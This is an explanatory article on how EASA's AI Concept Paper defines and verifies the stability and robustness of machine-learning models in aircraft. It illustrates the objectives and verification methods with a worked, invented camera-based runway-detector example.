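# Robustness of machine-learning models in safety standards: stability under foreseeable conditions and robustness in adverse conditions

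## What do stability and robustness mean for a learned model?

In engineering, robustness is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings depart from the ordinary. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. When such a model is used in an aircraft, the people who certify the aircraft need to know whether small fluctuations in the input leave the output nearly unchanged, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the stability of the model. They also need to know whether the model still behaves acceptably in fog or snow, on unfamiliar inputs or under deliberate attack, which EASA calls robustness in adverse conditions.

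The division appears most explicitly in Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on artificial intelligence, a guidance document published in March 2024. The vocabulary may still change, because EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 in June for ten weeks of comment. The agency also proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it had not yet responded by September 2026 to the comments on them.

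### How a learned component differs from programmed software

Aviation engineers usually decide what a system must do, break that down into written requirements for each piece of software, and write code that implements them (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*). The current standard requires them to trace requirements to code and code back to requirements, so that they can justify every line of embedded code by a requirement.

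A learned component, the part of a system that contains a machine-learning model (EASA calls it the AI/ML constituent), breaks this chain at both ends, because nobody can write the requirement completely or trace the trained model back to it. No text or drawing covers every appearance of a runway across weather, light and the quirks of individual sensors, so developers collect images, perhaps millions of them, and hope that these cover what the requirement leaves out. Training then produces a long arithmetical expression of weights and biases, and Vidot and colleagues point out that none of these corresponds to a functional requirement. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from the aerospace, car and rail industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write that data determine the behaviour of a learned component in the way that instructions determine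 the behaviour of classical software.

This matters because the established meaning of robustness depends on requirements. In DO-178C, the avionics software standard (ED-12C in its European edition), robustness means how far a program continues to work correctly "despite abnormal inputs and conditions". According to Delseny and colleagues, a developer shows this by specifying how the software should behave on abnormal inputs, reviewing the design and code to confirm that the protective mechanisms are there, and writing test cases with invalid values, failed input data or overflowing timers.

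Testing how software handles abnormal airspeed readings is straightforward. A requirement might state that valid speeds run from 0 to 450 knots and that the software must flag anything else, so a tester feeds in −1, 451 and a missing value. For camera images, no such range separates normal inputs from abnormal ones. If each pixel is a number from 0 to 255, a picture of dense fog and a picture taken through a lens with an insect on it both consist entirely of valid numbers, so both pass a range check.

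Delseny and colleagues conclude that when the input space is too large to specify, as in pedestrian detection, abnormal conditions cannot be defined exactly, and testers have to evaluate robustness against unknown conditions. Familiar test methods are also less effective. Testers of ordinary software sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and try a few from each, but such classes are extremely hard to define for sets of pixels. Checking which lines of code a test runs does not help much either, because most inputs run through the same code whether the output is right or wrong.

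They respond by using two properties. The first, which is close to the old sense, is that the system performs its intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs. The second is coherence, which means that similar inputs produce equivalent responses. EASA makes nearly the same division.

### Noise and fog in a runway detector

A camera-based runway detector can serve as an example, using invented numbers. A camera in the aircraft's nose produces greyscale images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. A learned model estimates from each image how many metres the aircraft is to the side of the runway centreline. AIN's *EASA addresses AI implementation updated concept paper* (2024) notes that the Concept Paper's use cases include a real example of such technology, a camera-based visual landing system from the company Daedalean.

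On a clear approach, the aircraft is 2.00 m left of the centreline and the detector reports 2.00 m. Electronic noise in the camera then shifts every pixel by one or two grey levels, and the reported offset changes to 2.04 m. An engineer can judge whether that change is tolerable by comparing the two outputs, and does not need the true offset to do so.

Suppose fog now hides the runway, so that the image no longer contains enough information to work out the offset. The system should then be judged by whether it does something acceptable, for instance withholding the offset and warning the crew, and not by how close its output is to the clear-weather output. Still reporting 0.30 m would be dangerous, even if the detector were perfectly stable in fog, giving 0.30 m on every foggy image with noise moving the figure by no more than a millimetre. Conversely, a detector may reliably withhold the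 offset in fog, yet its output may jump by 3 m in clear air when a little noise reaches the sensor.

### The definition of stability

EASA defines the stability of a model as keeping its input-output relations under small perturbations, and writes it as

$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon, \qquad x, x' \in X,\quad \delta, \varepsilon \in \mathbb{R}_{>0}.$$

Here f is the model, x is an input, and x′ is a second input that differs slightly from it; both belong to the input space X. The double bars give the distance between the two images on the left, and between the two outputs on the right, which is in metres for the detector. The thresholds δ and ε are positive numbers, and the arrow means that whenever the first inequality holds, the second must hold too. If δ is 3 grey levels on any pixel and ε is 0.10 m, the condition requires the two reported offsets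 to differ by less than 10 cm whenever every pixel differs by less than 3 levels.

The left-hand distance depends on the metric chosen. For example, an image might brighten by 10 grey levels throughout, which a pilot would barely notice, or a dark patch of 30 by 30 pixels, 200 levels away from the original, might cover the runway threshold. If distance means the largest change in any single pixel, the brightening measures 10 and the patch 200. If it means the square root of the summed squared changes, the brightening measures 10,000 and the patch only 6,000, so the harmless change is now the larger one. A claim of stability therefore has no clear meaning unless the metric is specified. Delseny and colleagues stress that such metrics are the analyst's choices, not properties of the world, and they list an acceptable measure of similarity between images among the open problems.

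The formula also doesn't specify who chooses δ and ε, or in what order. If a developer may choose δ after seeing ε, and make it as small as necessary, the property is uniform continuity, which every neural network built from continuous operations has on a bounded set of inputs. It would then be almost worthless as safety evidence. The condition is useful only when δ is large enough to cover the fluctuations the camera actually produces and ε is an error small enough for a safe landing.

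For models that output a label, such as "runway" or "no runway", Delseny and colleagues define a variant for a single input: a network is locally robust at x if it assigns the same label to every x′ closer than δ. No useful classifier can have this property everywhere. A long series of edits, each smaller than δ, can turn a picture of a runway into a picture of a meadow, and if no single edit may change the label, both pictures must get the same label. A useful classifier therefore can't be locally robust at some inputs near the boundary between labels. The same argument restricts the detector's offset less, because the reported offset may still change by up to nε over n steps.

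During development, f stands for two different functions. The trained model is the model at the end of training. Engineers then adapt it to the computer that will run it in service, which produces the inference model. This step removes whatever is used only in training and may change the number format, for instance to fixed-point arithmetic. Delseny and colleagues warn that even slight changes to the weights at this step can adversely affect the model's behaviour. A detector that outputs 2.00 m on the developer's workstation might output 2.03 m on the flight computer, and its response to noise might also change. EASA therefore sets stability and robustness objectives for each model.

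### Accuracy, generalisation and the stability of the learning algorithm

Stability differs from accuracy, the closeness of the model's outputs to the truth, because the formula for stability doesn't include the true offset. A detector that always reports an offset 3 m too far to the left can still meet any stability requirement. High accuracy is usually an average, which can hide large errors. If a detector is 15 m wrong on 10 of 10,000 test images, those ten failures add only 1.5 cm to its mean error. Delseny and colleagues consider average performance over a data set definitely insufficient for deciding whether a system is safe.

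Generalisation is good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose developers trained the detector on images from 40 airports over one year and held out 10,000 images from the same airports and year. An average error of about 0.2 m on both sets would suggest good generalisation, while 0.05 m on the training images and 1.5 m on the held-out images would suggest that the model had memorised its training examples. If no images in either set were taken in fog, neither result would show how well the detector works in fog.

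Theorists express generalisation as a bound on the gap between the error r over all possible data and the error r̂ measured on a training set S. In the form that Vidot and colleagues give, abbreviated here,

$$\Pr_S\big(|r - \hat r_S| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This bound uses the same letters as the stability formula, ε and δ, but with different meanings, and no term in it describes the distance between two inputs. Here ε is the permitted gap between two error rates, which depends on the complexity of the model and the number of examples. δ is the probability that the bound fails because the training set was unrepresentative.

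Learning-algorithm stability concerns the training procedure. EASA defines it as ensuring that the model does not change much when the training data are perturbed. It lists replaced data points, added noise, labelling errors and the random starting values of the parameters as possible causes of instability. To check it, developers could replace 500 of the detector's 100,000 training images, train again, and run the old and new detectors on the same pictures. If the offsets agree within 5 cm, that is evidence that the algorithm is stable. A test of model stability would instead compare one model's outputs on two inputs.

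EASA's glossary defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its performance under all foreseeable conditions. For a learned component, EASA splits robustness into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions, and it lists model stability in a separate entry. Much of the research literature uses "robustness" more narrowly. For example, Vidot and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" to mean giving the same outputs when the inputs vary within a region, which is essentially what EASA calls stability.

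### The conditions a model may meet

The remaining terms describe where an input lies relative to the conditions the component was designed for. The operational design domain is the set of operating parameters, with their ranges and distributions, within which a learned component is designed to work. For the detector, these might include distance to the runway, visibility and the height of the sun. EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on another, so the domain might include night approaches only if the runway has edge lights. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) explains that the limits derive from a wider operational domain for the whole system, which comes from early analysis of the mission and its environment.

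An edge case is a situation that is rare on one parameter of this domain, such as visibility near the lower limit. A corner case is rare on two or more parameters at once, such as poor visibility together with a sun just above the horizon. Both are defined by rarity, not difficulty, so exceptionally clear air could also count as an edge case. When a corner case falls outside the intended function, EASA calls it infeasible and places it outside the domain.

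A singular point is an input at which the model's function is undefined or not well behaved. If the detector converts pixels to metres by dividing by the runway's apparent width, the result is undefined when that width is zero. Read literally, the definition also covers points where the function is not differentiable, which EASA names as one form of bad behaviour. Many neural networks use the function max(0, x), which has a kink at zero, so they have such points throughout their input space, though most of these kinks are harmless.

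An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but it can still lie within the operational design domain. For example, an airport might install a new type of runway light after the developers have collected their images. Distance, visibility and sun height would all be within range, but the training data would contain nothing like the new light. EASA calls data outside the range of at least one parameter an "outlier". It calls an input a "novelty" if it appears to belong to the domain only because the domain's description lacks a parameter.

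An adversarial input is one that someone has searched for or constructed to make the model fail. EASA's glossary does not define the term. Its nearest entry is "evasion", an attack that uses small perturbations of the input to cause large changes in the output. The glossary's example is a visual landing assistant that alerts the pilot to a nonexistent object because someone has projected images onto the runway. Perturbations can also be invisible to humans. Delseny and colleagues reproduce a 2014 result by Szegedy and colleagues, in which such noise led a network to classify a picture as an ostrich. An input like this violates the δ–ε condition, since x′ is very close to x but f(x′) is not close to f(x). EASA nevertheless counts adversarial cases among the adverse conditions, so its categories of stability and robustness overlap here.

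## What do EASA's objectives require?

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA turns the definitions of stability and robustness into numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval for a learned component. For most objectives, EASA also lists "anticipated" means of compliance, the kind of evidence it expects to accept. Objectives coded LM (learning management) concern training and the trained model, while those coded IMP (implementation) concern the inference model.

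The checks come in two rounds because of a development process that EASA worked out with Daedalean in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a W-shaped version of the V-shaped cycle used in systems engineering, in which work goes down from requirements to implementation and back up through verification. In the W, engineers collect data, train a model and verify it, then convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify the converted model.

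Under LM-02, EASA asks the applicant to record, before training starts, the metrics for stability and robustness and the levels that will count as acceptable. δ, ε and the distance measure naturally belong in this record. The applicant therefore proposes them, and EASA, which gives no figures, can accept or dispute them. Fixing the values early makes it harder to pick a δ that suits the finished model. An applicant could still do so, because EASA also expects applicants to go back and change the learning settings when verification reveals a shortcoming.

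### The learning algorithm: LM-11

Under LM-11, EASA asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. EASA says the result could vary with disturbances in the training data, random starting values, the optimisation method and the tuning of hyperparameters (settings that control training, such as the learning rate). In EASA's view, an applicant who manages these effects can support the claims that the algorithm is stable and that the training process is repeatable.

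The other models that training could have produced matter because developers retrain, even though only one trained model ends up in the aircraft. If replacing a few training images yields a noticeably different detector, developers can infer little about the new one from evidence gathered on the old one, and a good test result may be partly due to luck.

EASA sets no threshold here and does not prescribe a method, but developers could use resampling methods such as k-fold sampling. EASA recommends these for a neighbouring objective, LM-07-SL, which calls for evidence that training is reproducible and estimates of how sensitive the chosen family of models is to its training data. With ten-fold sampling, the developers of the runway detector would divide their 100,000 images into ten parts and train ten detectors, leaving out a different part each time. If nine detectors report an offset of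 about 2.00 m for an image and the other reports 2.90 m, the developers have found an instability. The same ten detectors could serve as evidence for both objectives.

### Stability of the trained model: LM-12

In objective LM-12, which corresponds to the δ–ε condition, EASA asks the applicant to verify that the trained model is stable over the whole operational design domain. The evidence consists of verification cases for "anticipated perturbations" in service, such as sensor noise. These cases should include nominal inputs (ordinary ones inside the domain), singular points, edge cases and corner cases.

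It is odd to require stability at a singular point. Suppose the detector calculates the offset by multiplying the runway's real width, 45 m, by the number of pixels between the image centre and the centreline, then dividing by the runway's width in pixels. (The numbers are invented, as before.) Underestimating the runway's width by one pixel changes the offset from 3.00 m to 3.01 m when the runway is 300 pixels wide, but from 3.00 m to 4.50 m when it is 3 pixels wide. At a width of zero the formula is undefined, so no choice of δ can make the offset stable.

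The sensible purpose of such cases is to find these points so that developers can deal with them. Developers might limit the domain to distances at which the runway is wide enough in the image, or have the model withhold the offset below some minimum width. But a model can pass the stability check at a harmless kink in the function without these measures.

### Robustness in adverse conditions: LM-13

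For LM-13, EASA expects test cases at singular points and in edge and corner cases inside the operational design domain, such as snow and fog for a camera. It also expects out-of-distribution cases and "adversarial" cases, by which it means cases that do not derive from the requirements but may affect the component's expected behaviour. This meaning is much broader than the attack by small perturbations described in EASA's glossary. For example, showing the detector a straight, wide road next to the airport could be an adversarial case, even without an attacker or a small perturbation.

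EASA considers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically instead of sampling them, a promising form of evidence for LM-13, but says that in the current state of research they seem to work only locally. It also suggests that optimisation tools could imitate an adversary by searching for an input that makes the model fail. Developers could then add the inputs they find to the data set and retrain. However, EASA notes elsewhere that going back to change the data or the training may invalidate the test data set, so that the applicant needs a new, independent one. The earlier results on stability and fog also apply only to the detector as it was before retraining.

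The pass mark is less clear, because no camera-based detector can maintain its usual performance when fog completely hides the runway. The pass mark for such cases has to come from the acceptable levels the applicant wrote down under LM-02.

When the acceptable result is a warning, something other than the trained model may produce it. EASA wants the requirements for a learned component to include detection of out-of-distribution inputs, and the surrounding system to monitor whether inputs stay within the specified boundaries. If the model reports 0.30 m in dense fog and a separate monitor blocks the figure before it reaches the pilot, the component as a whole has behaved well even though the model has not. The applicant could show the component's good behaviour under IMP-11, where EASA asks for tests of the integrated component on its target computer with its sensors connected. The evidence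 listed for LM-13 includes nothing about monitors, so the applicant would have to agree with EASA on how much credit to give a monitor.

### Generalisation bounds: LM-14

Under LM-04, EASA asks the applicant for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which the applicant then checks on the test data set under LM-14, recording the evidence. For example, the detector's developers might state that its average error on unseen images from the same distribution will exceed its average error on the training images by no more than 0.10 m. If the training error is 0.20 m, a test error of 0.24 m would support that bound, while a test error of 0.45 m would be strong evidence against it.

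EASA expects this to be harder for unsupervised learning, in which the training examples do not include correct answers. This is one reason it will at first accept that technique only at the lowest assurance levels.

### The same checks on the inference model: IMP-09 and IMP-10

After the model is converted for the flight computer, the applicant verifies its stability again under IMP-09 and its robustness in adverse conditions again under IMP-10. For IMP-09, EASA repeats the list of evidence from LM-12 almost word for word. For IMP-10, it keeps the edge, corner and out-of-distribution cases from LM-13 but omits singular points and adversarial cases.

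An applicant might hope to avoid the repetition by showing that the two models hardly differ. EASA does ask for tolerances on that difference, under IMP-01, and for verification under IMP-06 that the conversion has not damaged the model's properties. Let f be the trained model and g the inference model, and suppose that their outputs never differ by more than τ on the same image. Then, for two images closer than δ,

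$$\|g(x') - g(x)\| \le \|g(x') - f(x')\| + \|f(x') - f(x)\| + \|f(x) - g(x)\| < \varepsilon + 2\tau.$$

If ε is 0.10 m and τ is 0.03 m, this guarantees only that noise shifts the inference model's output by less than 0.16 m. To guarantee 0.10 m without a new test, the developers would have to keep the shift in the trained model's output below 0.04 m. They would also need to know that τ holds for every image concerned. EASA mentions running both models on the same test images as one way to confirm that properties are preserved, but this measures the difference only on those images.

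If the applicant could prove a small τ for all inputs, the results of an adversarial search on the trained model would largely carry over to the inference model, and repeating the search would add little. Without such a proof, rounding the weights might introduce a failure that the trained model did not have. EASA gives no reason for omitting the adversarial cases. They arguably still belong under IMP-10, because the objective refers to "adverse conditions", and the glossary counts adversarial cases among these.

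### Completeness: LM-16

In objective LM-16, EASA asks the applicant to confirm that verification of the trained model is complete: that the test procedures and results are correct, that verification covers every requirement, that the performance evaluation covers all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain, and that the stability verification covers the whole domain. The list does not include robustness in adverse conditions.

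Testers cover all pairs as a compromise when there are too many combinations to try. If the detector's domain had ten parameters, each divided into five bands, there would be 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, full combinations. Covering all pairs would mean covering only 1,125 combinations of two bands (45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each), and a single test image covers 45 of them. This tests every corner case that involves two parameters, but it can miss one that needs three, such as haze, a low sun and a wet runway together.

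EASA doesn't demand complete coverage of adverse conditions. This is reasonable for out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, because they have no agreed list and nobody could say when testing had covered them all. That reason doesn't apply to edge and corner cases inside the domain, where the parameters and their ranges are known and a coverage target would be feasible. EASA does demand stability over the "whole" domain. No one can test every possible image, so presumably the applicant has to cover the domain's parameters, such as distance and visibility, rather than every arrangement of pixels.

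The parallel objective for the finished component, IMP-12, has nearly the same list but omits the item on stability. An applicant therefore has to verify the inference model's stability throughout the domain under IMP-09, but the final completeness check doesn't explicitly include it.

### A reading that makes the objectives fit together

The table sets out which cases EASA lists as evidence for each of the four checks.

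| Cases | LM-12: stability, trained model | LM-13: adverse conditions, trained model | IMP-09: stability, inference model | IMP-10: adverse conditions, inference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | yes | no | yes | no |
| Singular points | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Edge and corner cases | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Out-of-distribution | no | yes | no | yes |
| Adversarial | no | yes | no | no |

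Edge and corner cases appear under both stability and adverse conditions, so the kind of situation can't distinguish the two. The glossary doesn't explain the difference either, because it leaves stability out when it divides robustness into parts, even though the objectives require a separate check for stability. In a passage on reusing models, EASA also lists generalisation, stability and robustness side by side, as if generalisation were no longer part of robustness.

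The most coherent interpretation, though EASA does not spell it out, is that the two checks test the same situation in different ways. Under LM-13, the applicant picks a hard point and asks whether the model's behaviour there is acceptable. Under LM-12, the applicant takes any point, hard or easy, and varies the input slightly around it. For example, an image with haze and a sun just above the horizon can supply a separate test case for each objective. For LM-13, testers would compare the reported offset with the true one, or check that the detector withholds it. For LM-12, they would add camera noise to the image and compare the offsets reported with and without the noise.

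This interpretation fits the examples, which are sensor noise under LM-12 and snow and fog under LM-13. It fits classic adversarial cases less well, because these also vary the input around a point. The word "anticipated" may help distinguish the two objectives. Under LM-12, the applicant tests perturbations that engineers expect from the sensor, while under LM-13 someone searches for perturbations that the requirements did not include. Formal methods also fit poorly, because EASA names them under LM-13, yet a proof that holds only near one point is just what a stability claim needs.

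The boundary between stability and robustness also depends on δ. An insect smear on the lens might alter a few thousand pixels by 50 grey levels. If δ is 3 grey levels on any pixel, the smear falls outside the stability claim and under LM-13, where EASA doesn't ask for complete coverage. A small δ therefore makes the stability check easier to pass and also reduces how much of the domain the applicant has to cover for conditions like the smear. Regulators would benefit from reviewing the choice of δ and the list of adverse conditions together.

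### Which applications have to meet the objectives?

In Chapter D of Issue 02, EASA adjusts the objectives to an application's AI level and assurance level. The AI level is Level 1 for assistance to a human and Level 2 for teamwork between human and machine. The assurance level is how rigorously engineers must develop an item, given how critical it is. For each objective at each assurance level, EASA specifies whether the applicant should satisfy it with independence (someone other than the developer also judges the work), should satisfy it without that requirement, or may decide whether to satisfy it.

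EASA says it will initially accept no learned component containing items at development assurance levels A or B, the two highest for aircraft equipment, citing limited experience with its guidance and a lack of means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives. The limit is stricter for air traffic systems, which use parallel scales. There EASA also excludes software assurance level 2 and assurance level 3, although its own table puts these in the same column as level C for aircraft, which it would accept. Applicants also may not lower the level of an item inside a learned component, for instance by arguing that another part of the system protects against its failure.

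A runway detector that steered a landing by itself would probably need assurance level A or B, and EASA would not accept it at present. One that advises a pilot who has the runway in view might qualify for a lower assurance level. However, the assurance level is largely independent of the AI level, and EASA notes that even an application at Level 1A, the lowest AI level, could be safety-critical.

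EASA acknowledges that full coverage of the learning objectives may be impossible in some cases, so falling somewhat short of an objective doesn't automatically end an application. The applicant should then reduce the remaining risk as far as the design allows and decide, under SRM-01, whether the system needs an extra layer of protection.

EASA expects developers to repeat some objectives when an approved system changes. If they want to use an approved detector at another airport, it expects them to repeat LM-11 through LM-14, IMP-09 and IMP-10. If they only move the detector to a new flight computer, it expects the LM evidence to stay the same, and they repeat only the IMP checks. If a supplier delivers a finished inference model that it has already verified on a target platform, EASA applies IMP-06 through IMP-11 but not LM-12 through LM-15.

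On a literal reading, nobody has to run adversarial cases on a bought-in inference model or an old model on a new computer, since LM-13 doesn't apply and IMP-10's short list doesn't include them. EASA's information-security objectives partly fill this gap, because they require the applicant to identify threats specific to machine learning, mitigate them and verify that the countermeasures work. But EASA's broad definition of adversarial cases includes ones with no attacker, and those could still go untested.

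### How the division developed

The first joint project between EASA and Daedalean, whose report EASA published in 2020, examined the challenges of using neural networks in aviation. According to Cima and colleagues, it concentrated on generalisation and performance guarantees and mostly set aside the computers on which models are developed and run. EASA later took its list of disturbances to the training data, now under LM-11, from a section of the 2020 report. The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied the move from the development computer to the aircraft. Its participants considered it fundamental that guarantees not be lost in this move, and the same concern underlies the IMP objectives.

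Issue 01 of the Concept Paper followed in December 2021 and organised its objectives differently. Its LM-11 combined the stability of the algorithm with the stability of the trained model, and EASA suggested that managing disturbances in the training data would support both claims. This is doubtful for the trained model, because ten retrained detectors may agree closely on every clean image while their outputs all jump by 3 m when the camera image contains a little noise.

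Issue 01 put sensor noise under robustness. For LM-12, EASA wanted test cases derived from requirements, as in the avionics software standard DO-178C, to cover noise and edge cases such as snow and fog. It also wanted adversarial cases, which it described as a kind of corner case, and out-of-distribution cases, which it described as tests at the limits of the operational design domain. IMP-08 repeated the whole list for the inference model.

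| Matter | Issue 01 (2021) | Issue 02 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | LM-11, together with the trained model | LM-11, on its own |
| Sensor noise, trained model | LM-12, under robustness | LM-12, under stability |
| Snow, fog, adversarial and out-of-distribution cases, trained model | LM-12, under robustness | LM-13, under adverse conditions |
| Generalisation bounds | LM-13 | LM-14 |
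| Sensor noise, inference model | IMP-08 | IMP-09 |
| Adversarial cases, inference model | IMP-08 | not listed |

In Issue 02, EASA took noise out of the robustness objective and combined it with the trained-model half of the old LM-11, which gave stability its own check. This is an improvement, since noise in the camera and noise in the training data call for different tests. The history also suggests why edge cases now fall under both stability and robustness. They belonged to a single robustness objective in 2021, which EASA then divided. The absence of adversarial cases from the inference-model check is harder to explain as a leftover from the earlier text, because that text included them.

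### Legal status and the proposals of 2025 and 2026

None of these objectives is law. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance, and warns that nothing in the document guarantees final approval. Until binding rules exist, however, the agency may refer to the objectives in a certification project through a project-specific document called a Certification Review Item. It also expects to refine the evidence for LM-13, LM-14 and IMP-10 with results from a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the project's task as recommending methods and tools for meeting the requirements on learned components.

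EASA is developing binding rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. In Issue 02, it planned first to write general AI rules and guidance for all of aviation, and then to analyse what each field, such as aircraft design or air traffic management, needs in addition. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 opened the first step. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the notice was published on 10 November 2025 and covers detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material on AI trustworthiness. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It hopes to extend the framework later to fields of aviation that the Act does not single out.

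*EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that the consultation lasted three months and that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that this second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations.

Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper is a separate document and, like Issue 02, would be guidance, not regulation. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026 and calls it the last Concept Paper in its current programme. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic and knowledge instead of learned parameters. It also covers Level 3 applications, or "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.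 In fog, it would no longer be enough for a runway detector at that level to withhold the offset and warn the crew, because there might be no crew on board to take over.

EASA's summary of the 2025 proposal and its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 describe scope and purpose. Neither lists changes to the definitions of stability and robustness or to the objectives based on them, so we can't use them to compare the proposal with Issue 02 on those points. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA includes "robustness testing" in the evidence that a system works within its declared operational domain, but that phrase doesn't show whether stability will still be checked separately.

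## How is stability verified?

To show that a model is stable, an applicant must first choose numerical values for δ, the size of the disturbance, and ε, the change in output that the system can tolerate. Testers can then try many disturbances, use the network's weights to prove a limit on the change in output, or modify the model to average its outputs over noisy copies of the input. These methods support claims of different strength, and for large camera images none yet covers the whole operational design domain.

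### Where δ and ε come from

The value of δ should come from measurements of the sensor or, before the sensor exists, from the tolerances in its specification. For the runway detector (again with invented numbers), engineers could point the camera at a fixed scene, record a few thousand frames and measure how much each pixel fluctuates. Suppose the fluctuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 grey levels. Setting δ at three standard deviations, or 1.5 levels, would be too small, because about 0.27% of readings fall outside that range. In an image of a million pixels, that is about 2,700 pixels per frame. A proof of stability would then apply to almost no real frames, because almost none would meet the left-hand side of the δ–ε condition. With δ at 3 levels, only about one frame in 500 contains a pixel beyond the limit.

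The value of ε depends on how much error the surrounding system can tolerate. Suppose the landing function is safe if the reported offset is within 0.50 m of the true value, and the detector is wrong by up to 0.40 m on clean images. That leaves 0.10 m for error caused by noise. An engineer who treats the two errors as independent might combine them as a root of summed squares and allow √(0.50² − 0.40²) = 0.30 m instead. This is risky because noise may change the detector's output most on the same images where the detector is least accurate.

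How long an error lasts also matters. If the flight computer averages ten successive offsets, it reduces independent noise by a factor of about three, but not the error from an overexposed camera, which is the same in all ten. An applicant could therefore justify a larger ε for flickering noise than for a lasting shift.

A single ε is not the only option. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a talk on neural networks that serve as surrogates, lets the input range within 5% of x and gives the output a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x). The model passes at x if

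$$\max_{z}\ \max_i\ \max\big(f_i(z) - u_i(x),\ l_i(x) - f_i(z)\big) \le 0,$$

where z runs over the permitted inputs and i over the outputs. Separate limits are useful when errors in one direction are more dangerous. For a model that predicts braking distance, for example, an applicant could tolerate a larger overestimate than underestimate.

### Brightness, blur and rotation

A common criticism is that pixel-wise distance represents real disturbances poorly. If δ limits the change in any pixel to 3 grey levels, the stability claim does not cover a harmless brightening of 10 levels, but it does cover a checkerboard pattern in which neighbouring pixels alternately rise and fall by nearly 3 levels, which the camera will never produce.

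The usual reply is to describe each disturbance by a parameter and limit the parameter instead of the pixels. Let T(x, θ) be the image x after a disturbance of strength θ, with T(x, 0) = x. The condition becomes

$$|\theta| < \delta_\theta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(T(x,\theta)) - f(x)\| < \varepsilon.$$

Here θ might be the number of grey levels added to every pixel, the width of a blur or a small angle of rotation. The limit then has a physical meaning. An engineer could, for example, derive the rotation limit from the play in the camera's mounting. There are also far fewer cases to test. If every pixel can change independently by up to 10 whole levels in either direction, there are 21 to the power of a million possible images, but if only the overall brightness can change by that amount, there are 21, and testers can run them all.

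*MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) distinguishes five levels of image perturbation: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. An applicant who tests only pixel noise has covered one of these levels.

Parameters such as camera angle are harder to combine with mathematical proof, because pixel values change in complicated ways as a camera turns. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems called MetaRoom that simplifies this. A simulated camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025 degrees, and the problem records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. Verification tools must then cover every image between those limits, including many that no camera movement could produce. The movements are also far smaller than the vibration of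 any aircraft, so a proof at this scale demonstrates the technique more than it provides evidence for a real camera.

### Sampling and the 3/n rule

The simplest check is to draw an image at random from the operational design domain, add noise drawn at random from the measured distribution, and count a failure if the two outputs differ by ε or more. If a share p of all such pairs fails, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

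$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n trials would produce no failures less than one time in 20. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.001. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

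One failure in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.0016. If developers then repair the model, they need 3,000 new trials before they can claim 0.001 again.

Sampling is hard to do without because it requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings and is equally valid for a network of any size. But the trials have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one approach share the same weather, light and airport, so for those factors they count as little more than a single trial. The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions the testers sampled, and it only limits the failure rate, whereas EASA's formula permits no failures.

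Random noise is a poor way to find the largest change in the detector's output. If the detector added up its million pixels with equal weights, raising every pixel by the maximum allowed would move the output as far as possible. Independent random changes within the same limits mostly cancel, so a typical random pattern would move the output only about 1/1,700 as far. Testers of robustness in adverse conditions therefore search deliberately for bad inputs.

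### A network small enough to check by hand

The difference between sampling and proof is easiest to see in a network with two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). At the point (0.6, 0.2) the two ReLU terms are 0.4 and 0.8, so the output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. Let each input move by up to 0.1, and let ε be 0.5.

In this region, x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.2 and 0.6, and x₁ + x₂ stays between 0.6 and 1.0. Both are positive, so the ReLU terms pass them on unchanged and the network reduces to f = x₁ − 3x₂. The output changes by at most 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.4, at the corners (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3), so the model is stable in this region.

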